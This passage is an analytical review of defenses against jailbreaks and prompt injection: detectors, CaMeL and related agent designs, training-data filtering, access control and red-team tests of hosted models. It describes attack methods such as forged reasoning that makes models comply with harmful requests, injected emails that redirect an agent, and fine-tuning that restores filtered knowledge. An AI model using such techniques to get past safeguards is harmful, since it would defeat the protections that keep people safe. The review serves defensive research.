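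Another check pairs each attack with a clean twin, the same conversation with the attack removed. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), the detectors' median AUROC fell from 0.99 in the standard test to 0.87 against the twins. Adding these pairs to the training data kept the median at 0.98 in applications the detectors had already seen. This suggests that better training data can fix part of the problem without a new kind of detector.

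Some results are much more favorable. In *BASIS* (2026), a classifier trained on any one of six types of injection also recognized the other five, though the attacks were non-adaptive and the six types may have had a lot in common. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports catching 99.98% of attacks from families withheld from training, with no false alarms. That test covered only attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions, and the detector's developers ran it.

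A more natural test is to try a detector on jailbreaks that appeared after its training, since new ones appear whether or not researchers design them. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime*, which compares jailbreak detectors to antivirus software. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, a large relative increase, though it still caught more than nine in ten. These results may slightly overstate the detector's performance, because the team sampled many of the jailbreaks by popularity, so popular old ones kept reappearing.

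Piet and colleagues found that retraining a jailbreak detector weekly cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless requests. The detector labeled the new training examples itself. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. They found that the detector could still miss completely new kinds of jailbreaks, and they assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade it.

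To show that a learned defense generalizes, its developers would have to withhold whole attack families and data sources from training, and measure detection at a low false-alarm rate on realistic traffic. The defense would also have to keep working on later attacks and against people who know how it works. None of the detectors in these studies has passed all of these tests. Most are better than a list of phrases, but their protection depends heavily on which examples their developers collected.

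A simple filter can beat a learned defense when the forbidden output is easy to define. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from its failures tried to extract secrets from nine defended setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is harder to build against jailbreaks, because an operator knows which secrets to protect but can't list every harmful answer.

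### Buffer-overflow papers and jailbreak papers

If small changes keep beating these defenses, it isn't clear that researchers should keep publishing them. Javier Rando argues in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that they mostly shouldn't. He thinks jailbreak research has become a contest for slightly higher success rates, in which people devise one more fictional scenario or encoding although researchers already know that role-play and encodings work.

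He takes the history of buffer overflows as his model. He says that after a famous article explained how to exploit them, the important work introduced new ways to exploit the flaw, such as reusing code already in the program, or new defenses, such as canaries, address randomisation and control-flow integrity, and that academics didn't write hundreds of papers about further examples. He likewise wants jailbreak papers to uncover new classes of weakness or break a defense that people believe is robust.

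This is good advice about what to publish at an academic conference, but he simplifies the history. People kept reporting individual buffer overflows in large numbers, though to vendors and vulnerability databases rather than in papers, and each report let somebody fix a flaw. A new variant of a known jailbreak can be similarly useful because a provider can retrain a classifier on it. It may belong in a collection like that of Piet and colleagues even if it doesn't merit a paper.

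The ICLR Blogposts version of the essay records three replies to Rando. One was that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help decide. He agreed, but thought that essays like his could still encourage reflection. Another was that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely accepted this, but would rather the newcomers worked on more promising problems.

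The third reply was that defenses may be improving. Rando granted that systems are getting more robust in practice, but credited most of the improvement to companies wrapping their models in complex systems that outsiders can't inspect. He considers this useful for protecting users now, but objects that determined attackers have still broken every system in some way, and that secrecy makes it harder to tell whether anyone understands the underlying problem. A provider that mainly wants to reduce harm could accept all of this and still be satisfied with a closed system.

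Nasr and colleagues' paper is hard to judge by his advice. They noticed no completely new strategy among their automated attacks, so by that measure the paper only repeated known weaknesses. But they broke 12 defenses that people might have relied on, which he considers worthwhile. The paper's main contribution was a demanding way to test defenses.

### Testing against people who adapt

That way of testing may remain useful longer than any of the 12 defenses. Nasr and colleagues trace the idea behind it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in an 1883 work on military ciphers that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Image recognition researchers learned to apply this principle after years of broken defenses.

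However, researchers don't always carry such a practice over to new problems. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers tested language-model defenses less well in 2025 than they had tested image defenses a decade earlier, even though some of the same people worked on both.

Researchers have adopted adaptive evaluation unevenly since then. *Revisiting JBShield* calls it a prerequisite for credible claims about safety, and Zhang and colleagues designed attacks against their own detector. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that developers of a newer group of defenses, which enforce rules outside the model, still mostly tested them on fixed benchmarks. It also reports an adaptive test of Progent, one of these defenses, whose developers had already done some adaptive testing.

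An adaptive test can show that a defense is broken but not that it is secure, because a better attacker may still succeed. The search program and human contestants both attacked 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one human succeeded in every one. If only the program had been used, about nine of the 29 would have looked secure.

Developers who attack their own defense also have a reason to stop early, so Nasr and colleagues ask them to release defenses in a form that others can easily attack. Zhang and colleagues had published MTK's code, which let Tehabsim and colleagues discover that it missed so many old jailbreaks.

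## Attempts to build structural defenses for language models

Most of the defenses in those experiments relied on a model to tell an attacker's instructions from ordinary text. David C argued in December 2025 that language models have no mechanism for this. A parameterised query works because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. The developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email all arrive as tokens in one sequence, and nothing in the model corresponds to the question mark in the SQL query.

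David C accepts that some existing defenses, such as marking which text is data, make attacks harder, but he thinks they impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. He advises designers to assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions and to limit what it can do when that happens.

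### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that a user can trick into using rights the user doesn't have. Suppose an office's print service can read every file on the network. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it. The service never checks whether he is allowed to read the file, so it prints it for him. The company can fix this by making the service use the employee's rights instead of its own whenever it opens a file.

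An assistant that reads a company's email and can also make payments is a deputy too, but it is harder to fix. The print service can identify which employee sent each request, while a language model has to work out from the text who is asking for what. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and wants ordinary software outside the model to restrict its actions. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model should have no more rights than the person whose text it is processing. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to make payments from the company's account, because the stranger can't.

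The rule is easy to enforce, but it prevents much of what people want from an assistant, such as paying the invoices that suppliers send. David C accepts this. He says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

### Role labels and writing style

A model without a built-in boundary may still be able to learn one. Providers already tag each part of the text that a model receives with a role, such as developer instructions, user message, model reasoning, or tool output. Training is supposed to teach the model how much authority each role has. For example, a web page arrives as tool output, so the model should use its information but ignore any commands in it.

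Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and then act on its conclusions. The researchers had another model write fake reasoning that concluded a harmful request was allowed, and pasted it after the request in the user's message. They tested 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. No model complied more than 4% of the time without the fake reasoning. When it was added, three models complied more than 80% of the time, and the other three, all versions of GPT-5, complied between 17% and 52% of the time.

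The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their arguments. Forgeries with absurd reasons, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for those with plausible reasons. Rewording the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the phrasing typical of the model's own reasoning reduced average success from 61% to 10%. Both versions had the same tag, which correctly marked them as the user's text.

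The team also put identical web passages inside different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognize the tag from the internal states of four open-weight models. They then put real users' messages inside tool-output tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear. The classifier still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier gave the planted command the lowest probability of being user text and 70% of the time when it gave the highest.

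These models therefore treat role labels only as weak evidence, which a convincing imitation can outweigh, so the labels can't serve as a security boundary. Rewording the forgeries may also have weakened them in some other way, but the classifier did measure a large drop in how strongly the model identified them as reasoning. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep roles apart better. The experiments also don't rule out a training method that would produce a reliable boundary, and Ye and colleagues hope that somebody will find one.

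Such a boundary would help against some jailbreaks. A model that could always distinguish its own words from the user's would not have treated the user's forged reasoning as its own. The boundary would also help against users who fake a message from the developer or invent earlier replies in which the model complied. But many jailbreaks involve no forgery. For example, a model could correctly identify a role-play request as the user's and still comply.

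### A plan that the email can't change

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, doesn't rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that CaMeL extends a design he proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and the planning model, which can use tools, never sees it.

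Suppose a user asks his assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob the price list. The planning model sees only this request, and turns it into a short program:

```
message = get_latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to = address, attach = "price list")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program one line at a time:

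1. It fetches the email and stores it under the name `message`, without showing it to the planning model.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns an address.
3. It records that `address` came from an email, which anybody could have written.
4. Before sending anything, it checks a rule that the assistant may write only to trusted addresses, such as those in the user's contacts. If the address isn't one of them, it asks the user.

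Suppose an attacker wrote the latest email. If it contains an order to forward all the user's invoices, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards invoices and the quarantined model can't add one. The attacker could instead write that Bob's new address is `mallory@example.com`. The quarantined model may return that address, and Willison's original design would then have sent Mallory the price list. CaMeL stops at the fourth step because Mallory isn't a trusted contact.

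The fixed program works like control-flow integrity, which lets a program make only jumps worked out in advance. The rule about addresses is a form of access control. Neither depends on recognizing an attack, which is why Willison prefers CaMeL to detectors. He considers a detector that catches 99% of injections useless, because attackers will look for the other 1%. This is reasonable for an assistant that anybody can email as often as they like, but too strong as a general rule, since attackers can lose time or their accounts through failed attempts.

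CaMeL controls where data goes, but not whether the data is true. If the user asks for a summary of the attacker's email, the attacker can heavily influence the summary. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules, and CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything, including sending the price list to Mallory.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

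*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of CaMeL with newer models. The team included Ilia Shumailov, who had also worked on CaMeL. They tried 949 attacks on each model in simulated workplaces, where a coordinating agent passes jobs to other agents that handle email, files or payments. They used only CaMeL's fixed programs and switched off its rules about where data may go.

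| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the evidence comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the attacks hardly worked on the other models even without CaMeL. The paper warns that the 0% attack success rate on GPT-5.5 may reflect weak attacks more than a secure model.

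Every attack that still worked had crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker had hidden an order in the applicant database. The coordinating agent never showed the database text to its planning model, but it pasted the summary, which carried the hidden order, into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. CaMeL lets that agent trust its instructions, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker, even though each agent was secure by itself.

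Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with the equivalent of a parameterised query. The coordinating agent must send its instruction and the outside data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains outside data. After this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models.

CaMeL also makes the assistant fail at more of its work. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, it reduced the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. CaMeL's planning model has to write its program without seeing any of the data, whereas a person processing a spreadsheet would normally open it first. Models that are better at programming seem to be less affected by this, so the drop may keep shrinking.

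Other teams found a larger drop in usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports that no attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it cut the completion of ordinary tasks by more than half on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. Both papers promote a rival defense, and the *SecureClaw* team had to adapt CaMeL's software to its test, so these figures may understate CaMeL's usefulness.

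CaMeL also did well against attackers who could learn from their failures. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model revise each injection up to six times, according to how often it had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised attack success against the detector PIGuard from 0% to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defenses overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. (Some of the team had developed another of the ten.)

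For some requests, the system cannot fix a plan in advance. If a user tells an assistant to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, whoever can edit the list decides what the assistant should do. Ma and colleagues found that, with no defense, 87.5% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded when the user had left the choice of action to outside text, compared with at most 63.9% when the user had named the action. A similar problem arises for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, since they normally decide what to click after seeing what is there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to these agents by having the planning model write a program with branches for what might appear on the screen.

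CaMeL is less effective against attacks that plant false data instead of commands. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time on an agent using GPT-5.2. CaMeL's fixed program cut this to 25%, and its normal data-flow rules cut it only to 23.1%. CaMeL also has a strict mode that tracks indirect influence, such as when untrusted text determines which branch of a program runs. This mode stopped every attack. CaMeL is strong evidence that a structural defense can stop planted commands, but users who also want protection from planted data have to accept tighter restrictions.

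### Six ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) places CaMeL in a family of six designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | Restriction | What planted text may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
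| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Change the wording of an email that was already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | The planning model refers to untrusted text by name and never reads it | Make the quarantined model return a wrong value |
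| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence what the system looks up |

The map-reduce design limits the harm a malicious instruction can do by restricting the output of the model that reads it. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices among a company's files and send them to the accountants, and one of the files contains an instruction to email everything to an attacker. If one model read all the files and also sent the email, it might obey. Under map-reduce, the model that reads this file can only answer whether the file is an invoice, so the worst the attacker can do is get the file sent to the accountants, which he could also have done by submitting a fake invoice.

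Like a browser's sandbox, these designs limit what attackers gain by taking control of a model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can no longer do arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents that depend on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL and the tests in *AutoDojo* both assume that the user's request can be trusted, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. If he asks how to make a nerve agent, the program only has to write an answer and show it to him. No outside text has influenced the program and no tool does anything forbidden, so CaMeL would not stop it. The planning model may refuse, but that depends on its training, which the user is trying to get around.

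Context minimization is a partial exception. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system first turns the customer's message into a database query for current offers. It then deletes the message, so the model writes its reply from the query results alone, without the customer's attempt at persuasion in its context. This is a structural defense against a hostile user, but it works because the dealer needs only a narrow range of replies, whereas a general chatbot usually needs the user's message to write its answer.

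A developer can also put a structure around a detector. In the Linux operating system, the kernel consults a security module before it allows a sensitive operation, such as opening a file. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to detectors that read a model's internal states. The system holds back each answer until the detector has checked it. Providers process many users' requests together to save computing power, so software can easily match a detector's reading to the wrong request. When the researchers left out the part that keeps readings from different requests apart, the system released 878 answers to harmful test requests that it would otherwise have refused.

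With a representative detector on a small open-weight model, the system reduced attack success from 39.4% to 3.3% on one benchmark, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The team didn't test it against attackers who had adapted to the detector. They also point out that the comparison with Linux fails in one respect, because the kernel checks the actual operation it is about to allow, whereas a detector supplies only a statistical signal that the answer may be harmful. The structure can guarantee that a check takes place, but not that its result is correct.

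### A model that never learned the dangerous part

Another approach is to keep the model from learning what a jailbreak would reveal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the text they used to train language models. They wanted the models to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons but otherwise be normal.

The filter had two stages. The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. Any training document with at least two of these terms went on to a classifier, which decided whether to remove it. About 92% of documents had too few terms to reach the classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing power that training took. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

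They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used public multiple-choice questions on subjects such as altering viruses as a proxy for real weapons knowledge. They removed many questions whose answers a model could guess without knowing any biology. Choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a version of the test in which the models couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

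The main advantage of filtering was that the missing knowledge was hard to restore through further training, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do. Circuit Breakers, which train a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material, rapidly lost their effect even when the further training used harmless encyclopedia articles. That training did not affect the filtered models, which also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

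O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this would stop a determined attacker. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. But those documents were already available to researchers who applied, and nobody knows how much truly dangerous text an attacker would need.

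Filtering is the closest of these defenses to memory safety, because it removes something that attacks need instead of trying to recognize attacks. If a model doesn't know how to alter a virus, a user can't get the method out of it by rewording his question. The filter is much cruder than Rust's compiler. Its first stage is a word list, the kind of defense that fails easily against jailbreaks. A word list works better here because the biologists whose papers it filters, unlike jailbreaking users, didn't choose their words to get past it.

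But a filtered model knows less biology, whereas a program rewritten in a memory-safe language can still do everything the old program did. The team found no loss on general tests, including school and college biology, but they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. A vaccine researcher would probably notice the loss, and the published results don't show how large it is.

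Filtering may also remove useful material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. It also mentions earlier research in which models sometimes seemed to know things that weren't in their training data. A stronger model might similarly work out some of the missing facts from what it does know, but a model with 6.9 billion parameters is too weak to test this.

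### Putting the missing page in the prompt

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well. Adding Circuit Breakers made them much worse at using the summaries, as intended. But when the attackers combined further training with summaries in the prompt, all the defenses failed.

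This matters less if the user has to find the paper himself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model probably adds little when it can find the information with a search tool, because a person could use the same tool. That seems right for simple facts, but it is less convincing for a beginner who has found ten papers and can't understand them, because language models are especially good at explaining and combining documents.

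Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Other researchers removed abusive and otherwise harmful text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be abusive or try to comply with a harmful request without knowing precise facts, whereas a laboratory method consists of details that appear in few documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A filtered model may therefore be as easy to jailbreak as any other, but its answer would be worse.

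This makes filtering most attractive for subjects that few people need and that overlap little with others. Some of the biology of dangerous viruses may qualify. Computer hacking is much less promising, because programmers need to understand the flaws hackers exploit in order to fix them.

### Access for verified users

A provider could keep a filtered model useful to vaccine researchers by giving only trusted users access to the dangerous knowledge. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest storing the missing material in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for those users. The idea relies on the filtered models' ability to use documents in the prompt, and they didn't test it.

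This is ordinary access control, which checks the account rather than the request. An unverified user gains nothing by rewording a request, because the model hasn't learned the material and the user's account can't access the database.

The protection depends on where the provider puts the check. If the provider uses a single unfiltered model and states in its instructions whether each user is verified, an unverified user could get the knowledge with an ordinary jailbreak, or perhaps by forging the line that says he is verified. The experiments on role confusion suggest that some models would accept the forged line. If the provider instead gives everyone the same model but switches off a safeguard classifier for verified accounts, forging the line achieves nothing, but unverified users can still get the knowledge by getting past the classifier. The provider has a structural defense against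 unverified users' jailbreaks only if it keeps the knowledge itself out of their reach, in a separate database or model.

Verified users can still misuse their access, and attackers may steal their passwords, but the provider has fewer accounts to watch. Suppose 5,000 of a service's ten million users have access to the database, and somebody misuses one in every thousand of those 5,000 accounts. The provider then has to find five accounts among 5,000 instead of among ten million. With so few accounts, it could have people review suspicious sessions even if most alarms were false.

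Restricting access blocks people who have a good reason to ask but can't prove it, such as students and independent researchers. Verifying accounts also takes time, which matters if a doctor needs an answer during an outbreak. A provider can reduce these problems by restricting very little, but somebody still has to decide which papers go into the database. The criteria for this choice are as hard to define as harmful help, although the provider can make the choice once for each document instead of for each question.

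Access control works only for hosted models. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't need an account, and they can put any document they have into the prompt. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on safeguards built in before release, such as filtered training data.

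## What tests of hosted models show about maintained detection

Structural defenses cover little of what a general chatbot does, so the companies that host the most capable models rely heavily on refusal training and safeguard classifiers. Nasr and colleagues showed that persistent attackers can beat many defenses of this kind. The best argument for keeping detection is that it can still greatly reduce the number of attackers who get harmful help, if a new jailbreak takes an expert hours to find and the provider blocks it soon after people start using it. Researchers have much better measurements of the effort needed to find a new jailbreak than of how long it keeps working.

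### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its red team, experts who act as attackers, looks for universal jailbreaks, often with the company that built the system. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the team found one for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

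But some systems had become much harder to break. Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the red team's work, compared how long his team needed in different cases:

| What differs | Quicker case | Slower case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
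| Company, recent models | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The institute credits the improvement to new refusal training, classifiers that monitor conversations, and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. Companies have concentrated this work on a few subjects, especially biological weapons, and a classifier built for one subject may offer no protection on another.

In a public contest that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Companies therefore can't expect more capable models to resist attack on their own, and have to keep paying people to work on defenses, as antivirus vendors do.

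### What an expert's hours measure

The UK government described the increase from ten minutes to seven hours as a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The arithmetic is right, but the two times measure different work, because the expert used an already public jailbreak on the first system and had to invent one for the second.

Suppose the public jailbreak had taken its inventor five hours. Inventing a jailbreak would then have taken five hours for the first system and seven for the second, a modest improvement. Most of the 40-fold difference would come from the second system's resistance to attacks that were already public. That resistance would still be valuable, because many more people can copy a jailbreak than invent one.

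The comparison also covers only two systems, and the institute does not say whether the same company made both. Davies found a tenfold difference between companies' recent models, so some of the change may be due to differences between companies rather than progress over time.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". His team had two years of practice, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. But seven hours is only a working day, which a terrorist group with one skilled member could easily spare. The institute also warns that its measure of success, how often the model complies, doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

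The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak may also become less informative as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of requests such a technique needs may matter more than the hours a person spends, because a provider can see the requests.

### Two generations of safeguard classifiers

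*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its safeguard classifiers. Its researchers write a "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible kinds of content, and use it to generate large amounts of artificial training text. To maintain the classifiers when a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate more text. Unlike a virus signature, which describes an attack somebody has seen, the constitution describes the content the company wants to block. The classifiers still learn from examples, so they may miss harmful content that looks unlike any of those examples.

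The 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that got past both. They switched to a classifier that reads each answer together with the request, which Glukhov and colleagues had accepted was outside their theorem about output filters. This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so they made it cheaper by checking conversations in stages:

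1. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to Claude's internal states, scores every exchange. It costs almost nothing because Claude computes those states anyway.
2. If the score is suspicious, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model also scores the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the separate model a weight of 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

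A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing power but doesn't block a harmless request, so the probe can flag many more exchanges than the system finally blocks.

Anthropic offered red-teamers bounties for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as a model without safeguards would. In the table, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

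| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty hunters | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

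The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but a single vulnerability is too few to show that it was more secure than the previous version. If the two had been equally easy to break, the red team would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about an even chance of finding no more than one. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the older design. That difference is harder to attribute to chance, although the systems guarded different models and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties between tests.

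Finding no universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bounty hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding one. They had found none in 569,000 attempts on the version without the probe either, but experts outside the program broke that version with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Some attackers who get past the classifiers end up with a less useful model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two jailbreaks. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The large difference suggests that an attacker could find a jailbreak that weakens the model less, and the UK institute's experts seem to have done so.

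### What it costs to keep up

The clearest gain is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as Anthropic's first version that read requests and answers together. The 2025 system had added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If the version that first read them together added about the same, the final one adds less than 1%.

False refusals also fell, though most of the reduction came before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but their rebuilt version of that system had already reached 0.073%. They measured the 0.05% in a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers recorded what they would have blocked without blocking it.

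These costs bear on the argument by Williams-King and colleagues that defenders can't keep up while attacks take far fewer resources than defenses. An earlier experiment that trained small language models to resist attacks, described in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), seemed to support them. Each doubling of the computing power used for this training doubled the computing power an attacker needed to do equally well. This is encouraging for defenders with a lot of computing power, but the defender started out using orders of magnitude more than the attacker.

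Anthropic's results suggest that a defender can also improve the ratio by making the defense cheaper, but they cover only the cost of running the classifiers. Anthropic also had to pay for the researchers, the bounties and the training, and will have to pay for much of this again as attackers adapt. A large provider can spread these costs over millions of users, but a small one may not be able to afford them.

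### Layers that miss the same attacks

Combining detectors helps only if they miss different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues checked for this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Scores from the probe and the separate language model agreed less closely than scores from two separate language models. Combining the probe with a language model also stopped more attacks than combining two language models, even though the probe needed almost no extra computation. This is good evidence that detectors with different inputs, here internal states and text, have partly different weaknesses.

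The detectors may still share other weaknesses. The probe learned from labels that another Constitutional Classifier had assigned, so it could have learned that classifier's mistakes too. The team also used the test results to choose how to weight the two scores, which tends to make a combination look slightly better than it is. Most importantly, the attackers who produced these exchanges weren't trying to beat this combination, and attackers who are trying to will look for weaknesses that the detectors share.

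### A test by outsiders

Anthropic ran or paid for most of the tests of its own classifiers, and OpenAI supplies most of the evidence about its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose the jailbreaks and had a commercial interest in the result.

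*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization, ran on four companies' models under the same conditions in July 2026. The tests used 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations put together by experts. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

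| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, out of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, calculated from the number of failed attacks. All the costs are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's software.

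This test helps show whether the defenses work like signatures. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so they wrote new versions of the underlying techniques. A list of known prompts would have missed most of these. The defenses on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore have detected something more general than exact wording, though the test can't show how much of this was due to detectors and how much to refusal training.

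Grok improved from version 4.3 to 4.5 in only one of five subjects. Ten of the experts' attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were universal for it on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model was no better or was worse.

The test supports the companies' claim that some hosted models now withstand a wide range of known techniques. But the zeros don't show that breaking the two stronger models would require spending $14,000, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from the target's responses, as Nasr and colleagues' did. FAR.AI is also not a complete outsider, since Anthropic thanks it and the UK institute for testing versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

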